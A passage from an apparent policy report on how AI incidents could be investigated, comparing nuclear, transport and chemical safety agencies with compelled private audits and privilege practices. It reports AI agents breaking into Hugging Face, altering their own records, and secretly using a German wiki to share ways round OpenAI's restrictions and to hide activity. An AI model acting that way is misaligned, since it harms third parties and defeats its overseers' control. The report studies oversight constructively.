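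The inquiry took 20 months. Within nine, Uber had resumed limited testing with two people in each car, Volvo's braking system switched on and the one-second delay removed. The investigators had discussed safety problems with Uber by then, so they may deserve some credit for these changes, but Uber had also carried out an internal review and arranged an outside one. The NTSB made only one of its six recommendations to Uber, which was to finish introducing a safety management system the company had already planned. The other five concerned federal and state supervision of such tests, which Uber's own inquiry had little reason to criticise.

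### How the nuclear regulator decides whom to send

The NRC both regulates nuclear sites and investigates events at them. In Management Directive 8.3, the NRC (2023) covers any event that poses an actual or potential hazard, so nobody has to be hurt before it investigates. It can respond at three levels:

- A special inspection, usually by staff from the NRC's regional office.
- An augmented inspection, for more serious events, by a team that may include specialists from headquarters or other regions.
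- An incident investigation team, whose members should as far as possible have had no significant role in licensing or inspecting the site. It reports directly to the NRC's most senior staff official, who answers to the agency's commissioners.

After an event at a power reactor, staff first check it against a list of warning signs, such as several failures in emergency systems, repeated failures of safety equipment, or unexpected interactions between systems. If the event matches any of them, analysts estimate its conditional core-damage probability, which is the chance that the reactor's core would have been damaged, given what had already happened and which equipment was unavailable.

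Take an invented example. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and two of its three emergency generators fail. The third works and nothing else goes wrong. Analysts estimate that the third generator had a 1 per cent chance of failing, and that staff would then have had a 0.3 per cent chance of not restoring power in time. The probability of core damage is

0.01 × 0.003 = 3 × 10⁻⁵,

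or about 1 in 33,000. A real analysis would add up many such sequences of failures.

The NRC divides these probabilities into five bands, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The highest band calls for an incident investigation team. The storm falls in the middle band, so officials would choose between a special inspection and an augmented inspection, which has a larger team. Under the NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), the regional office must consult headquarters about any event at or above 10⁻⁵, because an augmented inspection becomes an option at that level. The options overlap so that officials can allow for uncertainty and for facts not reflected in the probability. They might send the larger team if other plants used the same generators. They would also consider how sure the analysts were of their estimate. If the third generator's chance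 of failing was really 5 per cent, the result would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, in the next band up.

Some events don't suit this kind of calculation, so the NRC also has written criteria that don't require a probability estimate. Under these criteria, it may consider a full investigation team simply because the circumstances are "not well enough understood".

An incident investigation team can have equipment left untouched until the team has examined it, and it formally interviews staff. It must also consider whether the NRC itself acted properly before and during the event. It does not assess whether the operator broke particular rules, which the NRC handles separately. The team has 45 days to deliver its report unless it gets an extension, and the NRC publishes it. The operator normally doesn't receive the final report for comment before the public does. OpenAI, by contrast, commented on six versions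 of the outside report about the July break-in before anyone else could read it.

The team is still part of the agency whose supervision it may have to criticise. The process for choosing a response has also had problems. The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, recommended that the agency define its screening process clearly, with examples, and periodically check how well the directive works (NRC OIG (2023)).

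### Checking the operator's own explanation

For many events, the NRC leaves the root-cause analysis to the operator and then examines it. In February 2021, for example, a fuel element overheated at a research reactor run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, because staff had not latched it properly. *NCNR Procedure Overhaul* (Griffin, 2023) lists the root causes that the laboratory identified: training that had not kept up with the reactor's needs, written procedures that left out steps for checking the latches, failure to enforce those procedures, inadequate tools for checking the latches, and inadequate management oversight of refuelling staff.

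NRC inspectors reviewed this analysis and the planned repairs, read the records, and interviewed staff and managers. They found seven apparent violations of NRC requirements. Violations are legal conclusions, so the laboratory may still have understood the causes correctly. Its own list of causes was already fairly critical of management.

At power reactors, supplemental inspections make this kind of check routine. The NRC carries one out after it has rated a problem as serious enough to need closer oversight. The operator first completes its root-cause analysis and tells the NRC that it is ready. The inspectors then ask:

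1. Did the operator use a systematic method and go into enough detail?
2. Did it consider earlier events of the same kind?
3. Did it look for the same fault, and the same underlying cause, elsewhere in the plant?
4. Will its repairs prevent a repeat, and has it set dates for them?

For more serious problems, the inspectors also assess for themselves how far the fault and its causes extend. If they find the operator's analysis weak, the NRC can keep the plant under closer oversight until the analysis improves. Under Management Directive 8.3, the first inspectors at a power reactor leave the judgement of long-term repairs to these later inspections so they can publish the facts sooner.

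Reviewing an analysis takes far less work than repeating it, and the operator remains responsible for understanding its own plant. But inspectors who start from the explanation an operator gives may adopt the operator's assumptions, as the FBI's analysts did with the Navy's theory about the USS Iowa. The NRC reduces this risk by stationing inspectors permanently at every US nuclear power plant, so it has independent knowledge of the plant before the operator writes its analysis.

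OpenAI's report on the July break-in would suit this kind of review. Inspectors could ask for the messages that followed the alert on 27 June and the training records behind the company's claim about cheating, without reconstructing the whole attack. They would need the authority to reject the report if the answers were poor.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990, and the board began work in 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*. It investigates accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage. It can enter sites, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify. The company supplies evidence and usually runs its own inquiry, as BP did after the Texas City explosion. Unlike in an NTSB investigation, the company's engineers don't join the federal team.

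The Chemical Safety Board publishes its findings, and the law bars their use in damages suits, as it does with the NTSB's. The board cannot fine companies or order them to change anything. Federal environmental and workplace regulators have 180 days to reply to its recommendations but may reject them. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, reports that companies tend to adopt the board's guidance anyway, but gives no figures.

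The agency does this with just over 40 employees and $14 million a year. METR, which also does other work, raised commitments of about five times that amount in six months of 2026. A government should therefore be able to afford a small board for AI incidents, though paying AI researchers competitive salaries could make it cost much more per employee.

The Chemical Safety Board's future is uncertain. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) confirms that the board's $14 million budget for the year to 30 September 2026 became law. President Trump again proposed no funding for the following year. Safety+Health counts this as his sixth attempt to close the agency since 2017, and Congress rejected the first five. At the start of June 2026, a House bill would have given the agency about $8.2 million, a cut of more than 41 per cent, and the Senate had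 not yet produced its version.

The administration has told OPB (2026), an Oregon public broadcaster, that it considers the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) unconstitutional. The CSB was then investigating a chemical disaster in Longview, Washington. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) points out that the president cannot abolish the board alone, because it exists under the Clean Air Act, and so he has asked Congress to stop funding it. An AI board created by statute could be just as vulnerable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's funding is more secure because it recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. Fees from a handful of AI developers could support an AI board in the same way, provided the developers had no say in how much it received.

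### Replacing, supervising or reviewing the company's analysis

The agencies differ most in what they let the company do and what they can make it do afterwards:

| | NTSB | NRC | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Transport accidents and some near misses | Actual or potential hazards at licensed sites | Releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial damage |
| Who investigates | Its own staff, with specialists from the parties | Regional inspectors, or a more independent team for the worst events | Its own staff |
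| Powers over evidence | Subpoenas and control of wreckage | Access to sites, interviews and control of equipment | Subpoenas and access to sites |
| Company's role | Supplies specialists, who work under NTSB direction | Often writes the main root-cause analysis, which the NRC checks | Supplies evidence and may run a separate inquiry |
| Publication | A public report with a probable cause | A public report, due in 45 days from a full investigation team | A public report with recommendations |
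| Duty to act | None for companies, but the transport department must reply | The NRC can order changes or keep a site closed | None for companies, but federal regulators must reply |

A separate inquiry like the Chemical Safety Board's depends least on the company's explanation, but its investigators need more expertise of their own. That would be a serious difficulty for AI, because only the developer has much of the information investigators need about a model's training. The NTSB's approach, which makes the organizations involved parties to the inquiry, handles this better. After the July break-in, a public investigator could have included OpenAI, Hugging Face and the designers of the ExploitGym test in one inquiry. Hugging Face would have had good reason to challenge an explanation that attributed the break-in to OpenAI's bad luck. But the other parties could have said little about how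 OpenAI had trained the research model, so the investigators would have needed their own specialists for that.

Reviews of the developer's analysis would suit less serious incidents, which will be far more common. One agency could use all three methods. The NRC already investigates some events itself and reviews the operator's work on others.

The NRC gives a full investigation team 45 days, while the Uber inquiry took 20 months and the Texas City inquiry almost two years. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the NRC's is a deadline rather than an average, and its team leaves rule violations and the decision to restart to others. The NRC's approach does show that an agency can separate urgent questions from slow ones.

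The rate at which companies adopt recommendations is a poor measure of an agency's success. An agency can raise that rate by recommending what a company already plans to do, as the NTSB did with Uber's safety management system. Regulators may also ignore an ambitious recommendation for years before it proves right. Long-term accident rates are not much better. Flying has become far safer since Congress created the NTSB in 1967, but engines, navigation and pilot training have also improved, so the accident rate doesn't show how much crash investigations contributed.

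### Conditions that AI developers lack

Some of the conditions that these agencies rely on don't yet exist in AI.

Large airliners must carry recorders designed to survive a crash. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to record and how long to keep it, and their agents can sometimes alter the records, as at least 96 transcripts from July show. The Uber inquiry also benefited from a second set of recorders made by another company. The nearest equivalent in an AI incident is the victim's data, such as the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, but an incident inside the developer's network may have no outside victim. A legal duty to store protected copies of agents' records would therefore be useful even before any investigative body exists.

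Aircraft of the same type fly for decades with largely standard parts, so a defect found after 20 months may still threaten thousands of passengers. An AI developer might have replaced its model several times by then. OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the July attack soon afterwards. Findings about that model alone may be of little use two years later, but findings about OpenAI's training methods, monitoring or management could remain relevant much longer.

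The NRC's probabilities also depend on long experience with pumps, valves and generators, and on detailed models of how their failures combine. Nobody has comparable data on AI agents, so an estimate that an AI incident had a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of becoming a catastrophe would be little more than a guess. The NRC's written criteria would be easier to apply to AI incidents. The July break-in would have met several of them, because it involved repeated failures, unexpected interactions between systems and behaviour that nobody fully understood. The alert of 27 June might have qualified for a small inspection two weeks earlier.

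Serious accidents in these industries are also rare enough for officials to look at each one. Suspicious events among AI agents are extremely common. The first stage of Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, almost all of them harmless. An AI investigator would have to rely on developers to sort these transcripts, and would need to check samples of the ones they discarded. A trigger like the Chemical Safety Board's would avoid most of this sorting, but would miss incidents like the July break-in.

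Finally, the NRC can insist on a better analysis because operators need a licence from the NRC to run a reactor. When it has serious concerns after an event, it can get the operator to commit to keeping the reactor shut down until the NRC agrees to a restart. AI developers in the United States need no licence to train or run a model, so an investigator with subpoena powers could learn what went wrong but have no way to stop the developer from running the same test again.

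## Private auditors ordered after a failure, and who chooses and pays them

A public investigator needs staff, legal powers and a budget that politicians may try to cut, as the Chemical Safety Board has found. When a company has a failure, some regulators avoid much of this expense by ordering it to hire a private firm to investigate. The company pays the firm and often chooses it, so the obvious objection is that the firm will try to please its client.

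Schemes that require a private audit after a failure cover US chemical plants, merchants that lose customers' card details, and British financial firms. They differ mainly in who chooses the auditor and who reads the report.

### Chemical plants

About 11,700 US facilities hold enough of certain toxic or flammable substances to fall under the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Risk Management Program. They include refineries, water treatment plants and food plants that use ammonia for refrigeration. Since 1996, all but the lowest-risk operations have needed a compliance audit every three years. The facility's own staff can do the audit, as long as at least one of them knows the process.

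EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (January 2017) introduced a requirement for an outside audit after an accident, along with a root-cause analysis by the facility itself. The outside audit is a compliance audit, so it need not explain the accident that led to it.

Both requirements have since changed with the presidency:

- In December 2019, under President Trump, the EPA repealed them. EPA cited security risks, regulatory consistency and costs among its reasons for the wider repeal.
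- In March 2024, under President Biden, it restored them, with a deadline of 10 May 2027.
- In February 2026, under Trump again, it proposed to abolish the outside audits or limit them to far fewer facilities. It did not propose to drop the root-cause analysis.

The 2017 version would not have applied until 2021 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, and the EPA repealed it before any facility had to comply. Some states and industry groups challenged the 2024 version in court. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the latest change as a proposal in September 2026. The EPA had expected to issue a final rule late in the year, according to Mondaq.

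### The EPA's argument about missing data

The EPA's main argument against outside audits is that nobody has shown they work. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) dismisses the evidence behind the 2024 rule as a handful of accident investigations that mentioned poor audits, plus some schemes that were voluntary or not directly comparable. None of that evidence measured whether replacing self-audits with outside audits improves compliance.

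That is a fair description of the evidence, but the EPA is partly responsible for the gap, because it repealed the requirement before the rule could produce any data. The agency still believes that some facilities audit themselves inadequately. It says that outside audits obtained through legal settlements have brought clear benefits, and that it would keep using them that way.

The agency also says it can't predict which facilities will have a second accident. However, of the 801 facilities that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 35 per cent had another within ten years. Between 2014 and 2023, 757 facilities, or about 6 per cent of those in the programme, had at least one reportable accident. By this rough comparison, which mixes two decades, a facility that has had an accident is more than five times as likely to have another in the next decade as a typical facility is to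 have any. The riskiest plants naturally have more accidents, but those are the plants an auditor wants to visit.

Industry's objections are mostly practical. Companies told the EPA that qualified auditors are scarce and that finding one is a burden. In 2016 a panel on small businesses convened by OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, recommended more study of whether outside audits were needed and whether facilities should choose the type of audit themselves. The EPA admits that it doesn't know how many auditors there are, and that a poor audit could do harm by diverting staff from real hazards.

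Cost is a weaker objection. EPA (2024) estimated that the audits would cost $7.5 million a year across the country, about 3 per cent of the 2024 rule's total cost. Root-cause analysis would add $0.7 million. Reported accidents at these facilities caused about $540 million of damage a year between 2016 and 2020. The audits would pay for themselves if they prevented around 1.4 per cent of that damage, but nobody knows whether they would.

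Supporters of the rule point to the people who live near the plants. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, counts more than 2,800 reported incidents since 2004, with 113 deaths. In 2024 the EPA argued that a community should not have to suffer a second accident before an objective outsider evaluates the facility. It says it still holds that view, but it now favors either dropping the requirement or limiting it to facilities that have had two accidents in five years.

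### A trial that would flatter the audits

The restricted version would last ten years, during which the EPA would study whether outside audits work. The agency proposes to compare facilities' accident records before and after their audits. This comparison would probably make the audits look effective even if they achieved nothing.

Take 1,000 identical facilities, each with a 10 per cent chance of an accident in any year. The chance that one of them has at least two accidents in five years is

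1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08,

so about 80 facilities would qualify for an audit. They would have had just over two accidents each. In the next five years they would average half an accident each, a fall of about three-quarters, simply because their bad luck had not continued.

The EPA could avoid this by auditing a randomly chosen half of the facilities that qualify. But only 57 facilities had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023, so ten years might produce little more than a hundred, too few to detect a modest benefit.

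### Who picks the plant's auditor

Under the 2024 rule, the facility's owner chooses and pays the auditor. The EPA has no list of accredited firms, but the auditor must meet written standards of competence, including experience with the type of plant. According to eCFR's *Third-party audits*, the owner may instead assemble a team led by an independent auditor. The EPA says this team can include the facility's own staff and people from a sister plant, who may know the equipment best.

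Everyone from the auditing firm must sign a conflict-of-interest statement and must not take a job with the owner for two years afterwards. The EPA now wants to drop the ban because it may deter scarce experts and because the agency has no evidence that it prevents accidents. The ban also has a large gap, since the rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Third-party audits*, doesn't count further audits for the same owner as employment. An auditor who hopes to be hired again therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

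The report goes to the owner, who has 90 days to decide how to respond to each finding. A senior officer must certify the response, and the company's board or an equivalent committee must receive a copy. The EPA would end the duty to inform the board, arguing that directors may not be the right people to act on an audit. According to Ramboll's *USEPA finalizes Risk Management Program rule*, the report must also summarise any significant changes between its draft and final versions. This lets readers see whether a serious finding disappeared after the owner saw the draft.

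Officials can order another outside audit if an auditor turns out not to have met the standards of competence or independence, according to J. J. Keller's *Compliance audits*. This power does not cover a qualified, independent auditor who does a poor job. However, officials can also order an audit if they find conditions that might lead to an accident. The 2026 proposal would remove both powers.

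### Merchants that lose card details

The payment-card industry orders investigations by contract. Visa, Mastercard and the other big card networks set rules for the banks that process card payments, and the banks pass those rules on to merchants. If thieves appear to have stolen card data from a merchant, a network can require the merchant to hire a firm known as a PCI Forensic Investigator. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the networks founded to write security rules for card data, accredits these firms.

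The merchant chooses a firm from the Council's list and pays it. A firm that recently assessed the merchant's security can't take the job, since it might have to explain why it missed the weakness. The investigation is much closer to a root-cause analysis than an EPA audit is, because the investigators establish how the thieves got in, which cards they could have copied, whether they still have access and which security rules the merchant was breaking.

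The report goes to the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card networks. The networks can use it to decide how much to charge the bank for fraud and replacement cards, and the bank usually passes the charge on to the merchant. A merchant would therefore like the report to describe a small breach, but the networks lose money if the investigator understates it. Their records of fraudulent purchases can reveal that thieves copied more cards than the report states. The Council can withdraw a firm's accreditation for bad work.

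These arrangements don't prevent honest mistakes. Affinity Gaming, an American casino company, hired the security firm Trustwave in 2013 after a theft of card data. According to Affinity's later lawsuit, Trustwave reported that the breach was contained, but another company, Mandiant, found that it was not. Trustwave disputed the allegations. If Affinity's account is right, the reassuring report harmed the client that paid for it. A company that wants its systems fixed has a reason to prefer a thorough investigator, even if it doesn't want the card networks to read the report.

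### Skilled persons in British finance

Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a regulator obtain a report on a financial firm from a "skilled person", who is usually an accountant, a lawyer or a consultant. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, uses this power. So does the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

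A regulator can order a review before anything has gone wrong if it suspects a problem. It can also order one to find out how far a known problem extends or to check that repairs are working. The regulator decides what questions the review must answer, so it can ask why a failure happened as well as whether the firm broke a rule.

The firm can hire the skilled person itself, but only someone the regulator has nominated or approved. Since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint one directly and recover the cost from the firm. The regulators keep a panel of companies vetted for different kinds of work, but can also use companies outside it. They consider conflicts of interest case by case.

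The FCA commissions dozens of these reviews in a typical year. A large one can cost the firm millions of pounds, and the firm has to pay even if the review finds little wrong. The firm therefore has a good reason to object to a wide scope, and some of those objections will be justified, because a consultancy that charges for its time may prolong the work.

The report goes to the regulator and the firm, and normally stays confidential. In January 2014 the FCA announced a review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers. The consultancy Promontory delivered its report in September 2016. The bank paid for the review, but the findings were highly critical of it. The FCA published a summary in November 2017, and the full text became public three months later only because a parliamentary committee released it. Customers who said the bank had ruined them waited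 well over a year after the regulator received the findings to read them.

If a skilled person's report is poor, the regulator can ask for more work, refuse to approve the skilled person again or remove it from the panel. Because the skilled person depends on the regulator for future appointments, it may have at least as much commercial reason to please the regulator as to please the firm that pays it. It may even be tempted to find problems that justify more work.

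| | EPA audit (2024 rule) | Card forensic investigation | Section 166 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reportable accident, or dangerous conditions | Suspected theft of card data | The regulator's judgement |
| Accreditation | None, only written standards of competence | The PCI Council's list | A vetted panel, with exceptions |
| Independence | Signed statements and a two-year ban on jobs with the owner | No firm that recently assessed the merchant | The regulator weighs conflicts |
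| Who selects | The facility's owner | The merchant, from the list | The regulator, or the firm with its approval |
| Who pays | The owner | The merchant | The firm under review |
| Who receives the report | The owner and its board | The merchant, its bank and the card networks | The regulator and the firm |
| If the work is poor | A new audit if the auditor was unqualified or not independent | Loss of accreditation | More work, or removal from the panel |

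### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of whether auditors try to please the companies that pay them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. After a court order in 1996, the state required many polluting factories to hire an accredited private auditor each year. The auditor measured the factory's pollution and reported it to the state regulator, but the factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

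Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. They took 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and divided them at random. For two years, 240 factories continued to hire their own auditors. The other 233 had audits under new terms:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
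- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers visited a random sample of the factories soon after the audits and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but according to the engineers' readings, 59 per cent did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they had decided in advance that a factory complied and then made up a plausible reading.

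Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new terms cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully when the central fund paid them, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to better auditors.

Pollution also fell at the factories with the new audits, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall came from the factories that had been polluting most, presumably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random for its regular audits.

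### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers introduced central payment together with random assignment, repeat measurements and bonuses, so they could not fully isolate its effect. A government that adopted only central payment might get much less improvement. The fixed fee was also high by local standards, which may have let auditors do work they previously skipped.

More importantly for AI incidents, the auditors were taking routine measurements. An engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and get a reasonably comparable reading, so a large gap suggests that somebody cheated or was careless. An account of why agents broke into another company can't be checked this way. Even the students with no stake in the answer often disagreed about where a failed agent run had gone wrong. A bonus for agreeing with a second team could therefore reward investigators for giving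 the most predictable answer.

The experiment also compared outside auditors with other outside auditors, so it did not test whether outsiders would have understood the causes of the pollution better than the factories' own engineers. The engineers probably already knew the causes well.

Payment can affect judgements as well as measurements. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds, whereas Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Before that year, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's on average. Once it too charged issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the agency had more to gain from a satisfied issuer. Credit ratings are opinions about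 what might happen, so they resemble incident investigations somewhat more than pollution readings do.

### Evidence that payment isn't everything

Auditors may also be lenient for reasons besides money. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. The number of violations auditors recorded depended partly on their training, and they recorded fewer at factories they had visited before. A central fund would not prevent this if it sent the same auditors back every year.

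Studies of company accounts are more reassuring. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the non-audit fees a struggling company paid its auditor and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might fail. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no evidence that American audits got worse the longer the lead accountant stayed with a client.

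The companies being audited paid all of these auditors, so the studies can't show what would happen if someone else paid. But the accountants had a lot to lose from a bad audit, because investors could sue them and, by the time of the later study, a public board was inspecting their work. The auditors in Gujarat had faced much less risk of exposure before the experiment. Repeat checks may therefore achieve a good part of what central payment does, as long as bad auditors lose work.

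A lottery may be a good way to choose an auditor, but a later experiment in Gujarat suggests it may be a poor way to choose whom to audit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan had the state regulator double its own inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator was already good at guessing which factories were the worst, and the researchers estimate that inspections it targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

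### Applying this to AI incidents

An AI regulator could borrow from several of these schemes. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would decide which incidents needed an outside investigation, set the questions and assign a firm. The regulator would receive the report at the same time as the developer and occasionally have a second team re-examine part of the evidence. The second team could repeat the factual work, such as counting how many agents had altered their records, even if it disagreed with the first about causes.

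Random assignment would be difficult at first because so few firms are qualified. Suppose that six can investigate a large break-in and that four of them already work for the developer or want to. That leaves two to draw from, and the developer can easily guess which one will be assigned. With so few firms, it would matter more to bar the developer from rejecting the regulator's choice or rewarding the firm with other business afterwards.

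Removing the fee alone would not make an investigator independent. METR took no payment for its work on the July break-in beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but it still depended on OpenAI for access. That dependence can influence an investigator much as the hope of next year's contract influences an auditor.

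## Whether compulsory investigation reduces candour or slows repair

Paying investigators from a central fund would give them less reason to please a developer, but it wouldn't make the developer's staff more willing to talk. Opponents of compulsory investigations worry that staff would become less willing. Engineers who expect an official inquiry might write less down, and their employer might stop looking for incidents that could trigger one. Compulsory investigations could also expose secrets and delay repairs.

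### How lawyers shape data-breach investigations

The best evidence on candour comes from companies that have been hacked. After a breach, an American company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the security firm that investigates. The company does this to get legal privilege, which lets it withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court. Privilege can extend to experts who help the lawyers give advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because a lawsuit is expected. A security firm's work gets much less protection if the firm works directly for the IT department.

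Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how this affects the investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They did not record the interviews, because early participants were uncomfortable being recorded, but one of the three always took notes. They later sent all the participants a summary of the findings to check.

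All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Another investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a particular server described as vulnerable in a report.

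Several lawyers were especially keen to keep recommendations out of writing. Suppose investigators propose nine repairs and the company makes three. If hackers later get in through one of the six weaknesses it left unrepaired, anyone suing the company can show that it ignored advice from its own investigators.

These habits can slow repairs as well as hide mistakes. Employees who knew the systems best often had to leave a call once they had answered the investigators' questions. Some requests for information had to go through the lawyers, and one investigator said evidence could disappear in the meantime. Without a written report, a company may also struggle to check a year later whether it has fixed everything. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but investigators said lawyers often garbled it.

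The practice of investigating without a written report seems to have spread after a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report in 2020. One lawyer estimated that the share of cases producing a written report fell from about three-quarters before the ruling to at most a quarter afterwards.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. They found many of the lawyers they interviewed through insurers' approved lists, which favour firms that handle large numbers of breaches, and they didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers. Investigators who resent taking orders from lawyers may also exaggerate. But the lawyers described much of this behaviour themselves, and they had little reason to invent it.

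### Whose argument the study supports

The study shows that fear of lawsuits can make an investigation less candid, as opponents of compulsion predict. But in most of these cases the company investigated voluntarily, and the lawyers it hired chose the investigators and set the scope. AI developers who ran their own inquiries would still fear lawsuits, so the study is stronger evidence against leaving inquiries to them than against compulsion.

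The main exception in the study was the theft of card data, where the card networks require an investigation and receive the report. After a large theft in 2013, the retailer Target accepted that people suing it could obtain that report, but it also ran a second inquiry under its lawyers and persuaded a court to keep that one confidential. The card networks' requirement therefore led to a record that the lawyers could not prevent, and Target could still get frank advice in private, though it had to pay for two investigations.

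How much companies tell a regulator seems to depend on what it can do to them. A state insurance regulator could usually make insurers share information about their own breaches, because it could threaten their licences. But many lawyers thought it wasn't worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission, which is now investigating the AI industry. They thought the agency either had too few staff to bring a case or was likely to be harsh however much a company cooperated.

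OpenAI's response to the July break-in partly fits the pattern, since OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. Outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020, according to a company report cited in the study. Whether OpenAI's lawyers limited what CrowdStrike wrote is not publicly known. They can't have suppressed everything embarrassing, though, because OpenAI published a long report that included missed warnings.

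Schwarcz and colleagues want to protect an investigation's working papers whether or not a lawyer runs it, and to require companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis in a standard form. For the shop's e-mail agent, the developer would have to disclose that an alert had gone to an inbox nobody read. An engineer's memo to the investigators about how the team should have prevented this would stay out of court. The division is sensible, although lawyers would certainly argue about which documents are protected.

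### Protecting what people admit

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA funds the scheme, but NASA runs it because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person has a clean recent record.

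NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme has received more than two million reports. This is good evidence that people use the scheme, but not that each report is frank or complete, since some pilots file mainly to protect themselves. The protection they get from filing also excludes accidents and crimes. Confidential reporting therefore supplements compulsory crash investigations.

Denmark provides a more direct test because it combined compulsion with protection. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report certain incidents, kept the reports confidential and exempted the people who filed them from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the previous year to around 980 in the first year of the new system. Some of the increase must have come from the wider duty to report, so the figures can't isolate the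 effect of protection, but they do show that a legal duty to report doesn't always discourage people from reporting.

English health care has gone further by protecting witnesses in the investigations themselves. Since October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body has been able to require documents and interviews, but it generally can't disclose what witnesses tell it. Anyone who wants that material for a lawsuit or an inquest must apply to the High Court, which weighs the interests of justice against the harm to future investigations.

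There is little evidence that this makes staff more candid. The law is recent, and no published study appears to have compared what staff say with and without the protection. Bereaved families can also fairly object to the protection, because they may want to know exactly what a nurse or surgeon admitted. In 2025 the government announced that it would move the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and can prosecute them. Staff might be less convinced by promises of confidentiality from investigators who work for their regulator, even if the law keeps investigation and regulation separate.

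An AI law could protect interviews and any documents that staff write for the investigators, while leaving transcripts, alerts and ordinary e-mails available to courts. An engineer could then explain why she ignored an alert without her explanation becoming evidence against the company, but a victim could still prove that the engineer had received the alert. If the law also protected ordinary e-mails, a developer could hide a damaging one by handing it to the inquiry.

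### The wiki incident

A company can avoid awkward questions more easily by not mentioning an incident at all. In late August 2026 the researchers Sydney Von Arx, of Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarises a Reuters investigation.

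The agents had taken over parts of the site in May and used them to share ways to complete tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide their activity. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

This evidence was circumstantial until OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after the Reuters story. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

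OpenAI denied a more serious claim, that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the July break-in and would not have belonged in a report about it. What the lawyers did is unclear from the public evidence. But no one disputes that OpenAI stayed silent, and a mandate can't have caused that silence because no law required an outside investigation at the time.

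A badly designed mandate could still make silence more attractive. Suppose that reporting an incident brings an investigation that costs the developer *C*, hiding it brings a penalty *F* if anyone finds out, and the chance of discovery is *p*. A developer that cares only about money reports the incident if

*p* × *F* > *C*.

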